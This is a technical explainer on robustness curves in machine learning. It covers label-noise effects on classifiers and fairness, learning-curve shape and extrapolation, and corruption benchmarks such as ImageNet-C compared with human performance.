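As the noise rate r rises, the correct class's share of the recorded labels falls toward one half in a straight line, but a majority vote of 25 labels stays reliable until the remaining margin is about as small as the random variation among them. Noise reduces the margin to (1 − 2r) times its original size, while the random variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes. The model therefore needs roughly 1/(1 − 2r)² times as much data to stay equally reliable, which is 2.8 times at 20% noise, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. With 625 votes instead of 25, the vote at 40% noise would be right more than 99.9% of the time.

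Cannings and colleagues derived the same factor for nearest-neighbor voting in large samples. Their formula implies that, with five features and the best number of neighbors at each noise level, the error above the unavoidable minimum is 1.6 times as large with 20% label noise as with none, and 4.2 times as large with 40%. Canceling these increases would take a training set 2.8 times as large at 20% noise and 25 times as large at 40%.

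Noisy labels can even help a model learn. If doctors record the more likely diagnosis in borderline cases, the records may list 70% of a group as ill when only 60% are, which makes it easier for the model to detect that most of the group is ill.

The share of bad labels at which accuracy drops sharply depends on how that share is measured. Some studies replace labels with random ones instead of flipping them. With two classes, half of the replaced labels stay correct by chance, so replacing 50% of labels makes only 25% wrong. The number of classes also affects where the drop occurs. With ten equally likely classes and errors spread evenly among the wrong ones, the correct label remains the most common until 90% of labels are wrong.

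### Errors in one direction

The cut-off moves if one class is mislabeled more often than the other. Suppose the records list 30% of ill patients as healthy but no healthy patients as ill. If the true probability of illness is η, the share of patients recorded as ill is 0.7η, which reaches one half only when η is about 0.71. A model trained on these labels therefore classifies a patient as healthy even if the true probability of illness is 70%.

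For the small classifier, this lowers accuracy only from 92.1% to 91.1%, but the share of ill patients it finds falls from 92.1% to 86.2%. More data won't fix this, because the model has learned the correct rule for the recorded labels. *Fast Rates for a kNN Classifier Robust to Unknown Asymmetric Label Noise* likewise states that standard nearest-neighbor voting doesn't approach the best possible accuracy under such noise, however much data it has.

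The sudden drop in accuracy also comes sooner. If the records list 45% of ill patients as healthy, accuracy is 85.6%. At 50%, the share of patients recorded as ill never exceeds one half, so the model calls everybody healthy and accuracy falls to 50%, although only a quarter of all labels are wrong. With unlimited data, the AUC would remain 0.977 up to that point, because the recorded share still rises with η and so the order of the patients doesn't change.

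Researchers who know the error rate can correct for it simply by changing the cut-off. If 30% of ill patients are mislabeled, a cut-off of 0.35 on the share recorded as ill restores the original rule. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* gives conditions under which researchers can recover the true class distributions without knowing the error rates. One condition is that a majority of the observed labels are correct.

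### Methods that fail early

Some methods lose accuracy however much data they train on, even when random label errors are equally common in both directions. One example is linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a normal distribution with the same spread. These errors leave its cut-off in the right place if the classes are equally common, but Cannings and colleagues showed that they almost always move it if the classes are unequal.

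In the paper's example, 10% of cases belong to the rare class and 30% of labels are wrong, so 79% of the cases labeled as rare belong to the common class. With unlimited data, the paper's formula gives an error of 8.6%, compared with the best possible 7.0%. The method finds only 15.5% of the rare cases instead of 46.1%. The increase in error looks small because always predicting the common class has an error of only 10%.

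Boosting can fail more severely. Methods such as AdaBoost add up the weighted votes of simple rules, choosing the weights to minimize a convex loss that penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Long and Servedio (2009), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, proved that for any such loss and any noise rate between 0 and 50%, there is a dataset that the method classifies perfectly when trained on clean labels but gets half wrong when trained on noisy ones.

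One small dataset has two features, u and v, and four examples that are all positive. One lies at (1, 0), one at (γ, 5γ) and two at (γ, −γ), where γ is a small number. The rule "positive if u is above zero" gets all four right. When γ is 0.03 and each label is flipped with probability 10%, the score that minimizes the average logistic loss, which LogitBoost uses, is about 2.6u + 6.1v. This score is −0.1 at (0.03, −0.03), so LogitBoost gets both examples there wrong.

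The example at (1, 0) causes the problem. Confident predictions on the examples with small values would require a weight on u of about 70, but with that weight, the wrong labels at (1, 0) would produce an extremely large loss. Training therefore keeps that weight low, and the model relies on v instead. Stopping training early or limiting the total weight doesn't solve the problem.

Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, traced this failure to the restriction to linear rules rather than to the loss or the algorithm, so the result doesn't show that all boosted models are fragile. A model that could treat the three locations separately would estimate a 90% chance of a positive label at each and classify all four examples correctly.

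*Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (Mazuelas and Álvarez, 2025) changes the training objective instead. Its method, RMBoost, minimizes the worst-case error over all data distributions on which the simple rules have nearly the same average agreement with the labels as in the training set. In practice, it maximizes the average agreement between the combined vote and the labels while keeping every vote between −½ and ½, which limits the effect of any single wrong label.

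They proved that random errors at the same rate in both classes don't raise the method's error if the training set is large enough. The terms for limited data in their bound grow by a factor of 1/(1 − 2r), so the guarantee weakens near 50%. Averaged over the eight datasets in their main comparison, the error rates were:

| Method | Clean labels | 10% of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 18.3% | 22.3% |
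| LogitBoost | 18.7% | 21.9% |
| XGBoost with a quadratic loss | 21.4% | 23.3% |
| RMBoost | 17.9% | 19.7% |

XGBoost with a quadratic loss lost about as little accuracy as RMBoost, but it started 3.5 points worse. On one dataset, RMBoost did worse than LogitBoost, with its error rising from 15% to 20% while LogitBoost's rose from 14% to 18%. RMBoost also becomes slow on large training sets.

### Random errors on 15 datasets

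Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, ran the broadest recent test of label noise in tables. They trained 22 models on 15 datasets with between 2,220 and 4 million rows, on subjects such as health, credit and unemployment. For random noise, they flipped up to 50% of the training labels. This table shows averages across datasets for six of the models, first with clean labels and then with 30% to 40% of them flipped:

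| Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noisy | AUC, clean | AUC, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust-GBDT (boosted trees designed for noisy labels) | 85.4% | 84.3% | 0.830 | 0.790 |
| CatBoost | 85.1% | 83.6% | 0.840 | 0.788 |
| FT Transformer (neural network, 13 datasets) | 85.1% | 84.0% | 0.824 | 0.810 |
| ResNet (neural network) | 83.8% | 82.0% | 0.810 | 0.769 |
| Simple neural network | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0.782 | 0.739 |
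| Support vector machine | 83.4% | 78.1% | 0.783 | 0.718 |

CatBoost lost only 1.5 points of accuracy but 5.2 points of AUC. Accuracy has little room to fall when one class is rare, and only about 1% of cases in the sepsis data are positive. The model became worse at ranking cases, which lowered its AUC, but most of its yes-or-no answers stayed the same.

Jackson and colleagues report "no significant degradation" up to 40% noise, based on an analysis of variance (p = 0.670). The test suits this question poorly because it treats the results at each noise level as if they came from unrelated groups of datasets. Differences in difficulty between datasets then count as random variation and can hide a consistent fall.

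Suppose that accuracy has a standard deviation of 12 points across 15 datasets, and that noise lowers it by 1.5 points on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Comparing the average accuracy with and without noise gives a standard error of 4.4 points, so the fall looks like chance. Calculating the fall within each dataset, as in the paired comparison of test rows described earlier, reduces the standard error to 0.08 points and makes the fall clear.

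In the paper's main table, average accuracy and AUC fell for all eight models from clean labels to 10–20% noise, and again from there to 30–40%. These results aren't independent, because the models share datasets, and a paired test would need the score for each dataset. But the analysis of variance can't establish that the models were unharmed, because even an average difference of 5.9 points between noise levels was not significant in its follow-up comparisons. The test detected a decline only at 50% noise, where the labels contain no information.

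Tuning also affects how flat the curve looks. With 30% noise, the FT Transformer lost 0.8% of its accuracy with the best settings but 2.2% on average over all the settings tried. A team choosing settings with noisy labels may not find the best ones. Accuracy also tended to fall more on tables with more columns, with a correlation of about 0.75 for CatBoost across only 15 datasets.

### Errors in one subgroup

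Real errors may affect some people more than others. Suppose that a quarter of the patients in the small classifier's population belong to a group with poor access to doctors, and that the records list 30% of the group's ill members as healthy. Fewer than 4% of all labels are wrong. A model that has group membership as an input will learn a cut-off of 0.71 for the group and 0.5 for everyone else. Overall accuracy falls only from 92.1% to 91.9%, but the model detects 86.2% of ill people in the group, compared with 92.1% elsewhere.

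Jackson and colleagues flipped 30% of the labels within one subgroup of each dataset, mainly in one direction, which made about 7% of all labels wrong. In the hypertension data, for example, they changed only positive labels of people in poverty. ResNet's AUC fell by 4.4% on average, nearly as much as the 5.0% it lost with 30% to 40% random noise. The FT Transformer lost a third less AUC than XGBoost, but its results depended more on its settings.

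Unlike the other kind of noise, the subgroup errors were both concentrated and mostly one-sided. One-sided errors move the cut-off even when they affect the whole population equally, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the extra harm comes from concentrating errors in a subgroup.

The researchers also measured four differences between groups:

- Equality of opportunity compares the share of positive cases that the model finds in each group. The gap grew by 0.216 on average, or almost 22 percentage points.
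- Equalized odds also takes false alarms into account. This measure worsened by up to 0.348.
- Demographic parity compares how often the model predicts a positive outcome. The gap grew by up to 0.143.
- Predictive parity compares the precision of positive predictions. The gap grew by about 0.1 for some models and hardly at all for others.

Changes in overall performance did not reliably match changes in fairness. On the public health coverage and income data, ResNet became much less fair while its AUC barely changed. On the hospital mortality data, its AUC dropped sharply but fairness stayed about the same. On the unemployment data, accuracy stayed around 97% while the opportunity gap of logistic regression, a linear model, rose from about 0.16 to 0.79.

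The paper also reports a 700% rise in unfairness on the unemployment data, but gives this figure for two different kinds of noise. Such percentages are hard to interpret, because a gap that grows from only 0.01 to 0.08 has risen by 700%.

Wrong labels also hurt models designed for fairness. The best of them, FairEG, lost between 0.8% and 3.6% of its AUC, but its AUC on clean data was already 24% below CatBoost's. The equalized odds measure of another, FairRS, worsened by more than 300%. Random noise could change fairness too. On data about colleges, 30% random noise nearly doubled a support vector machine's equalized odds gap, from 0.065 to 0.124.

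Unfairness can also appear outside the group with the most label errors. When the label error rate in a hospital dataset rose with patients' age, the equalized odds gap was larger for people aged 30 to 40, who had fewer wrong labels. Jackson and colleagues attribute this to false alarms caused by the excess of positive labels among older patients.

### TabPFN with wrong labels

Two studies suggest that TabPFN tolerates random label errors well. In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the model's second version on two simulated problems from Cannings and colleagues, with 10% to 40% of training labels flipped. With clean labels, it matched the best possible classifier once it had more than 2,000 training examples. With 30% noise, it came close with 5,000 or more. On small training sets, it did much worse at 40% noise than at 30%, as expected, since noisier labels require more data.

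Linear discriminant analysis failed on both problems, and nearest-neighbor voting was generally less robust than TabPFN. TabPFN was also more accurate than either method on clean data, so its robustness didn't come with lower accuracy there. These results come from simulations with five features, and three newer versions of TabPFN have since appeared.

*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* reports no decline in TabPFN's AUC with up to 35% of labels flipped. The test used 6,000 training rows and 16 features, only two of which were informative. By the 1/(1 − 2r)² rule, 6,000 labels with 35% noise are worth about 540 clean ones, which may be plenty for a problem with two useful features. The result may therefore not hold for a harder problem or a smaller table. Other models might also have shown no decline on the same data, but the study didn't test any. It also measured only AUC,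 which isn't affected by a shifted cut-off.

### Errors in the test labels

Wrong test labels lower a good model's measured accuracy and flatten its robustness curve. If a share e of the test labels is wrong at random, every difference in accuracy is multiplied by 1 − 2e, so with 20% wrong labels a true fall of 10 points appears as 6. Jackson and colleagues cite estimates that up to 10% of the test labels in widely used benchmarks are wrong. At 10%, a perfect model would score 90%.

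If e is known, a researcher can reverse the distortion:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

For the small classifier, which scores 75.3% with 20% wrong test labels, the correction gives (75.3 − 20)/0.6, or 92.1%. It also turns an uncertainty of 1 point in the measured accuracy into 1.7 points, so the test set must be about 2.8 times as large for the same precision.

Random errors in the test labels don't change which of two models has the higher expected score, but one-sided errors can. Suppose the records list 30% of ill patients as healthy in both the training and the test data. The original classifier, with a true accuracy of 92.1%, scores 79.5% against these test labels. The model with the shifted cut-off has a true accuracy of 91.1% but scores 80.2%. A researcher who trusted the test labels would pick the worse model, and a larger test set would make this mistake more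 likely.

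## How does accuracy depend on the amount of training data?

With fewer training examples, a model estimates its rule less precisely and usually makes more mistakes. As examples are removed, accuracy tends to fall slowly at first, then steeply once few remain.

The small classifier has a fixed rule, so this example uses a similar one that learns from training data. Each patient has 50 independent measurements with variance 1. The first has mean +1 in ill patients and −1 in healthy ones. The other 49 have mean 0 in both classes, so they carry no information about the illness. The classifier, called a nearest-mean classifier, averages N training examples from each class and assigns a new patient to the class with the nearer average. With unlimited data, it would use only the first measurement and its accuracy would be Φ(1), or 84.1%.

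The classifier gives each measurement a weight equal to half the difference between the two class averages. The first weight is close to 1. The others should be 0, but each average has a random error with variance 1/N, so each weight has an error with variance 1/(2N). Over 50 weights, the squared errors add up to about 50/(2N) = 25/N. An ill patient's weighted sum then has a mean of about 1 and a variance of about 1 + 25/N, so

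accuracy ≈ Φ(1/√(1 + 25/N)).

| Examples per class (N) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 25 | 76.0% |
| 50 | 79.3% |
| 100 | 81.4% |
| 500 | 83.5% |
| 1,000 | 83.8% |
| Unlimited | 84.1% |

This is a leading-order approximation. It ignores small effects, including random error in the midpoint between the two averages, that would lower the accuracy at N = 25 by roughly another 0.2 points. An exact formula is hard to obtain even for such a simple rule. *Asymptotic Properties of the Misclassification Errors for Euclidean Distance Discriminant Rule* (2014) also uses an approximation, for cases where the number of features is comparable to the number of examples.

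The share of data removed is a poor measure of severity by itself. Removing half of the examples lowers accuracy by 0.3 points if the classifier starts with 1,000 per class, but by 3.3 points if it starts with 50. The horizontal axis should therefore show the number of examples that remain.

### Drawing the smaller training sets

To make such a curve from real data, a researcher usually trains models on subsets of different sizes and tests them all on the same test set. Viering and Loog mention a less wasteful alternative, testing each model on all the rows left out of its training set. But the test set then shrinks as the training set grows, so some points on the curve are less precise than others.

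Researchers can nest the training sets, so that each one contains all the smaller ones. This imitates a growing collection of data and makes neighboring points on the curve easier to compare. But an unlucky first batch affects every later point, so they should repeat the whole sequence with the rows in a different order. *Births are difficult to predict* (2026), a study based on surveys and population registers, instead drew separate random subsets, 30 for most sizes, and tested every model on the same held-out people.

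The spread in results between such subsets understates the uncertainty when the subsets are nearly as large as the full dataset. Two random subsets that each contain 90% of the rows share about 90% of their rows, so their results will be similar even if a new sample of people would give a different answer.

A stratified subset has the same class proportions at every size, which reduces random variation. If 1% of patients are ill, an unstratified subset of 100 has a 37% chance of containing no ill patients, and many methods can't train on a single class. But a clinic that collects 100 new records can't choose how many of the patients will be ill, so an unstratified curve is a more realistic estimate of the accuracy to expect from a small dataset.

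A model's best settings also change with the amount of data. A model that averages the 25 most similar patients may work well with 10,000 rows, but with 30 rows it averages almost all of them. Viering and Loog therefore recommend retuning at every size, but the study of births kept its software's default settings at every size.

### Losing a region, a period or a group

Removing training data at random leaves a smaller sample of the same population. Real losses are often systematic, as when a hospital closes, a year of records disappears or one group of patients refuses to take part. More data from the remaining sources may not make up for such a loss.

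Suppose the training data lack every ill patient with x₁ above 1, perhaps because another hospital treats the severe cases. The average x₁ for ill patients then drops from 1 to 0.20. The earlier classifier that uses only x₁ puts its cut-off halfway between the class averages, so the cut-off moves from 0 to −0.40. Accuracy on all patients falls from 84.1% to 82.3%, and collecting more records from the same hospital would not prevent this. The missing patients make up a quarter of the rows, but losing a random quarter of a large table would have almost no effect. The test set must still contain the severe cases, or the curve will not show the loss of accuracy.

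Adding data can cause the same problem, for example if a clinic for mild cases contributes its records. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026) studies training sets that mix a random sample with correctly labeled but unrepresentative examples. Standard techniques for proving that a model will do well on new cases can't show that the extra examples are harmless.

### Curves that get worse with more data

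*LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) tested whether learning curves are monotone, so that more data never increases the average error, and convex, so that each added example helps less than the one before, as researchers often assume. Its database covers 24 methods and 265 datasets, but the main analysis uses 72 carefully selected datasets and leaves out two of the methods. In that analysis, without feature scaling, 11.1% of the curves were not monotone, 10.3% were not convex and 14.3% failed at least one of the two tests.

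The training sizes start at 16 rows and grow by about 9% at each step. For each curve, the researchers ran 25 repeats, found the pair of sizes with the largest rise in average error from the smaller to the larger, and tested that rise with a paired t-test. Because they had picked the largest of many differences, they used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance level by the number of pairs. A curve with 40 sizes has 780 pairs, so a rise is significant only if its p-value is below 0.00006. The convexity test works the same way but uses three sizes and checks whether the middle point lies above a straight line between the other two.

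This correction is strict, so the tests probably miss many small violations. But the 25 repeats reuse rows from the same dataset, so they are less independent than a t-test assumes.

A few methods cause most of the violations. The table gives the percentage of the 72 datasets on which each problem occurred. Peaking means the error rises and then falls again, and dipping means it ends significantly above its lowest point.

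| Method | Not monotone | Not convex | Peaking | Dipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, sigmoid version | 61.1 | 33.3 | 2.8 | 56.9 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43.1 | 47.2 | 37.5 | 1.4 |
| Simple neural network | 18.1 | 26.4 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Ridge classifier (linear) | 18.1 | 20.8 | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 18.1 | 13.9 | 2.8 | 19.4 |
| Nearest neighbors | 4.2 | 2.8 | 0 | 8.3 |
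| Random forest | 1.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Gradient boosting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some methods have more dipping than non-monotone curves because the test for dipping involves fewer comparisons and is less strict. The overall figure of 14.3% depends heavily on which methods are included, and a team that uses boosted trees can expect far fewer violations. All the methods ran with default settings, so tuning might remove some violations. Standardizing the features reduced the share of neural network curves with a violation from 29.2% to 6.9%, but it did not help linear discriminant analysis.

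### Why the error peaks

A peak often appears where the model has just enough flexibility to fit its training data exactly. Take a linear model that predicts a number from 50 independent features by least squares. The true weights have squares that add up to 4, and the target also contains noise with variance 1, so always predicting the average gives an error of 5. When several sets of weights fit the data perfectly, the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squares. For normally distributed features and n training examples, the expected squared error is

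1 + 50/(n − 51) if n is at least 52,

4(1 − n/50) + 1 + n/(49 − n) if n is at most 48.

| Training examples | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 |
| 25 | 4.0 |
| 40 | 6.2 |
| 48 | 49 |
| 52 | 51 |
| 60 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.05 |

When the model has 50 weights and about 50 training examples, only one set of weights fits every example exactly, including its noise. Some combinations of features barely vary in so small a sample, so fitting the noise takes very large weights, which make predictions for new cases inaccurate. With 25 examples, many sets of weights fit exactly, and training can find one whose weights are small. With 1,000 examples, the noise largely averages out.

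A robustness curve that starts at 60 examples would therefore show the error falling from 6.6 to 4.0 as a researcher deletes 35 examples, even though nothing is wrong with them. A well-tuned penalty on large weights can remove the peak. The nearest-mean classifier has no peak because it isn't designed to fit each training example.

Yan and colleagues found that linear discriminant analysis peaks when the number of training rows is close to the number of features, as theory predicts. Their figure of 37.5% is probably too low, since about 15% of the datasets have fewer than 16 features and would peak before the smallest training size. The neural network peaks because the software trains on small batches of rows, and at certain training sizes the last batch contains only one or a few rows, which disrupts training. With batches of 200, for example, this happens at 401 rows.

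Dipping, in which more training data make a model less accurate, can occur when the model can't represent the correct rule and is trained to minimize something other than the error being measured. A small sample may happen to give a good rule, but a large one reliably leads to the rule that best fits the training objective, even if another rule has a lower error.

Even a sensible method can get worse with more data on a particular problem. Viering and Loog give the example of a learner that starts by assigning heads and tails equal probability. If the coin is fair, these probabilities are already correct. After one flip, the learner assigns a probability of 2/3 to the side that came up, and its expected logarithmic loss rises from 0.69 to 0.75.

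Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a statistical model. *On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that if the model has the correct form, more data always improves the fit for normal distributions and some related families, measured by expected logarithmic loss. In these cases, each additional example also helps less than the one before. An AI model, GPT-5.2 Pro, found the proofs. The result doesn't cover models of the wrong form, for which earlier work had already found exceptions.

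### Fitting a formula and extrapolating

A team that wants to know how much more data to collect can fit a formula to the first part of the curve. The two classic forms for the error with n examples are

power law: a × n^(−b) + c,

exponential: a × e^(−bn) + c,

where c is the error with unlimited data.

Exponential curves can occur when the classes are far apart. A method that copies the label of the nearest training example is then wrong only if all n examples belong to the other class. If there are two equally common classes, the probability of this is 2^(−n). Overlapping classes tend to produce power laws. For example, when N is large, the nearest-mean classifier's accuracy is about 300/N percentage points below 84.1%, which is a power law with b = 1.

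No single formula fitted best in all the studies in Viering and Loog's review. The power law fitted best in several, but in a study of decision trees on 121 datasets, the exponential had the lowest error in 64 cases and the power law in 13. For large neural networks, one group reported values between 0.07 and 0.35 for the power law's exponent, b. Halving the excess error takes 2^(1/b) times as much data, which is twice as much for b = 1, about 7 times as much for b = 0.35 and about 20,000 times as much for b = 0.07.

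Extrapolating from very small samples can fail even without random variation. Suppose a team measures the nearest-mean classifier at N = 5, 10 and 20 and gets the formula's exact accuracies of 65.8%, 70.4% and 74.8%. A power law through these three points predicts about 98% at N = 1,000, but the true value is 83.8%. The error has hardly begun to level off by N = 20, so the points contain almost no information about its limit. A power law through points at N = 25, 50 and 100 predicts 84.6%, which is much closer but still above the highest accuracy the classifier can reach with any amount of data.

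The power law fails here because the slope of the curve changes with N. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) lists these "broken power laws", whose exponent changes at a characteristic size, among the known irregularities of learning curves. *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models* (2026) notes that extrapolations from pilot data have varied in accuracy, and that adding similar data from outside sources made them more accurate.

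One safeguard is to check when the fit becomes stable. For classifiers of motion-sensor data, *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) fits a curve to the smallest training sizes and measures its average percentage deviation from a curve fitted to nearly all the sizes. This check requires results from experiments with larger training sets, but it can guide similar projects.

Non-monotone curves are harder to fit. In tests by Yan and colleagues, a power law's typical squared error was more than ten times as large on these curves as on monotone ones, even at training-set sizes included in the fit.

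Extrapolating learning curves matters when choosing a model because the curves can cross, so the model that does better in a pilot study could do worse on the full data. In a comparison of logistic regression and decision trees that Viering and Loog cite, the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with trees ahead on the larger samples. Learning curves also show how much less data one model needs to match another. For example, TabPFN matched CatBoost with half the rows.

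### Predicting from noisy records

Measured learning curves themselves contain random errors. In *How Noisy Is Too Noisy?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gherasa (2025) tested how these errors affect extrapolation. Gherasa used curves from LCDB 1.1 to train LC-PFN, a neural network that learns from many past learning curves how they usually continue. Gherasa then added random noise to the first part of other curves and had the network predict their last 20 points.

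Without added noise, the accuracy predictions were off by 3.7 percentage points on average. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 points raised this error to 5.0, noise of 10 points to 7.6 and noise of 30 points to 20.7. Copying one measurement with noise of 10 points would give an average error of 8 points from the noise alone, so the network may have followed the last few measurements too closely.

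Smoothing the noisy curve with a moving average before prediction reduced the error at the highest noise level from 20.7 to 6.4 points. Also gradually adding light noise during training reduced it to 5.3 points, close to the original network's error of 3.75 points on clean curves.

The higher noise levels are extreme. For a model with 80% accuracy, a random error of 10 percentage points corresponds to a test set of only 16 rows, and an error of 5 percentage points to 64 rows. The smoothing also works better because the added errors are independent from one point on the curve to the next, which might not be true with nested training sets and a shared test set.

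The error on clean curves may underestimate the error on new datasets. Gherasa split the curves at random, and the 27,275 test curves far outnumber the 6,360 possible combinations of 24 methods and 265 datasets. Many must be repeats of the same experiment, so the network had probably trained on curves very similar to the test curves.

### Sample size and other damage

A smaller training set can make a noise curve steeper or flatter, depending on where the noise enters. This table shows the nearest-mean classifier's accuracy after adding noise with a standard deviation of 2, using the same approximation as before:

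| Noise | N = 25 | N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 83.8% |
| All features, training data only | 65.8% | 82.7% |
| The 49 uninformative features, test data only | 65.9% | 82.7% |
| The informative feature, test data only | 65.8% | 67.2% |

Noise in the training data raises the variance of each reading from 1 to 5, so the classifier needs five times as many examples for the same accuracy. This noise lowers accuracy by 10.2 points at N = 25 but only 1.1 points at N = 1,000. Noise in the uninformative test features has a similar effect, because the classifier trained on little data still gives those features some weight. In the last row, where the informative feature becomes noisy, the classifier trained on more data loses 16.6 points and the one trained on less data loses 10.2, because the former relies almost entirely on that feature.

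Noise curves measured with different amounts of training data are not comparable. If one paper trains on 500 rows and another on 50,000, the difference between their curves may come from the sample size instead of the models.

Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, found a similar relationship in neural networks. They replaced random pixels in the training images but kept the labels correct and the test images clean. With 80% of the pixels replaced, accuracy was still about 70% or higher on three ten-class datasets of small images. They showed that under heavy noise, a wide network behaves like a nearest-mean classifier. The useful part of its output grows in proportion to the number of training images, while the random part grows only with the square root of that number. If the share of intact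 pixels halves, keeping the same ratio of useful to random output takes four times as many images.

More data helps less when irrelevant noise is present in both the training and test data. Training noise then causes larger errors in the model's weights, and test noise affects predictions through those errors. *When predict can also explain* (2024) finds that, for a nearest-mean classifier in this case, the tolerable noise variance grows only with the square root of the number of examples, so doubling it takes four times as much data.

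Label noise also does less harm in large training sets, as the 1/(1 − 2r)² rule implies. Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, trained image classifiers on 10, 100 and all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photo collection. When half of the training labels were wrong, accuracy fell from 62.3% to 50.8% with 10 classes and from 64.5% to 45.9% with 100, but rose from 73.8% to 74.8% with all 1,000. This comparison doesn't isolate sample size, because the number of classes changed too. Peng and Jin also doubled the training computation at that noise level, which they believe explains the rise.

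A model can need far more training data to stay accurate under worst-case changes to its inputs than to be accurate on clean data. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two normally distributed classes with d features. There, a single example can be enough for 99% accuracy on clean data. But if an attacker may shift every feature by a small fixed amount, any method needs roughly √d times as many examples, apart from a logarithmic factor. With 10,000 features, that is about 100 times as many. In the paper's experiments on photos of house numbers, clean accuracy leveled off well before accuracy under attack did, so more data can still improve robustness after it stops improving clean accuracy.

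## How are robustness curves drawn for image and language models?

Blur, image compression, typing errors and garbled speech have no common unit, whereas noise in a laboratory measurement has a natural one, the standard deviation. A blur of 2 pixels and typing errors in 10% of words are both exact amounts, but you can't tell from those numbers which is worse. Researchers therefore set severity levels by convention, and their choice affects the shape of the curve.

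Suppose an image classifier loses 5 points of accuracy for every pixel of blur. If levels 1 to 5 stand for blurs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 pixels, the curve is a straight line. If they stand for 1, 2, 4, 7 and 11 pixels, the same classifier's accuracy seems to fall faster with each level.

### ImageNet-C

The best-known convention for images comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, each at five levels of severity, and called the result ImageNet-C. The corruptions fall into four groups:

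- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each corruption has its own settings, so level 3 is only the middle of that corruption's range. Fog often hides an object more than a change in brightness does, so a model that does better with level 3 brightness than with level 3 fog may not be any better at coping with brightness.

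To combine the results, Hendrycks and Dietterich divided each model's errors by those of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's error rates at levels 1 to 5) / (sum of AlexNet's error rates at levels 1 to 5).

The mean corruption error is the average over the 15 corruptions. Dividing by AlexNet's errors stops the hardest corruptions from dominating this average, but it also makes the same improvement count for more where AlexNet's error is lower. Suppose AlexNet has an average error of 80% in fog and 50% with changed brightness. A model with errors of 72% and 42% improves on both by 8 points, but its corruption errors are 90% for fog and 84% for brightness.

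According to the paper, any baseline can be used, even one that is always wrong. The choice can still change which model ranks first. For example, a second model with errors of 64% in fog and 48% with changed brightness has a lower average error than the model above (56% against 57%) but a higher mean corruption error (88% against 87%).

A model can get a good score simply because it makes few errors on clean images. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the errors that corruption adds:

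relative corruption error = (sum of the model's increases over its clean error) / (sum of AlexNet's increases over its clean error).

ResNet-50, a network from 2015, did better than AlexNet on mean corruption error (76.7%) but slightly worse on the relative score (105%). Its clean error was 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%. These figures imply that corruption raised AlexNet's average error to roughly 77% and ResNet-50's to roughly 59%, so ResNet-50 still made fewer mistakes but lost slightly more accuracy. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness itself had barely changed between the two. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images (25.6%) but had better scores on both measures (73.4% and 92.8%).

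### People as a reference

Vision scientists can compare people and models without a common unit by testing both on the same images. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) ran 12 such experiments for *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, most with five or six participants, and collected 82,880 responses. Participants saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or car. The researchers kept the display short to limit people to a single glance, because the three networks in the comparison also process an image in one pass.

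The researchers plotted accuracy against the strength of the remaining signal, which lets a reader compare the signal strengths at which people and networks drop to, say, 50%. Relabeling the horizontal axis moves all the curves together, so it can change how large the gap looks but not which curve drops first.

People and networks did about equally well on images without color. People did slightly better on low-contrast images and much better on images with added noise, blur or rotation. Under strong noise, one network answered "bottle" for almost every image. An earlier version of the study, *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), suggests that networks may treat noise as part of an object's texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the object.

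Human accuracy also sets a minimum for a network's avoidable loss, as a retrained model's accuracy does. If people recognize 60% of the objects at a noise level where a network recognizes 20%, at least 40 percentage points of the network's loss are avoidable. Human accuracy isn't the upper limit, though, because networks trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that kind. This training transferred badly to other kinds. A network trained on images with random black and white pixels dropped to the chance level of 6.25% on another kind of noise that looks similar to the human eye.

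Later work replaced the separate levels with a continuous scale. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) uses a severity scale from 0, for the original image, to 1, when no visual information remains. It calculates severity from Visual Information Fidelity, a formula that estimates how good an image looks to a person compared with the original. A blurred image and a noisy one with the same severity should therefore look about equally degraded. But networks may rely on details that the formula treats as unimportant, so images that look equally degraded to people may not be equally hard for networks.

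### Noisy images in training

A study from the German Aerospace Center shows how arbitrary the levels can be. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, damaged the small photographs of CIFAR-10 in three ways:

| Damage | Mild | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
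| Random black and white pixels (share of pixels) | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Blur (standard deviation in pixels) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

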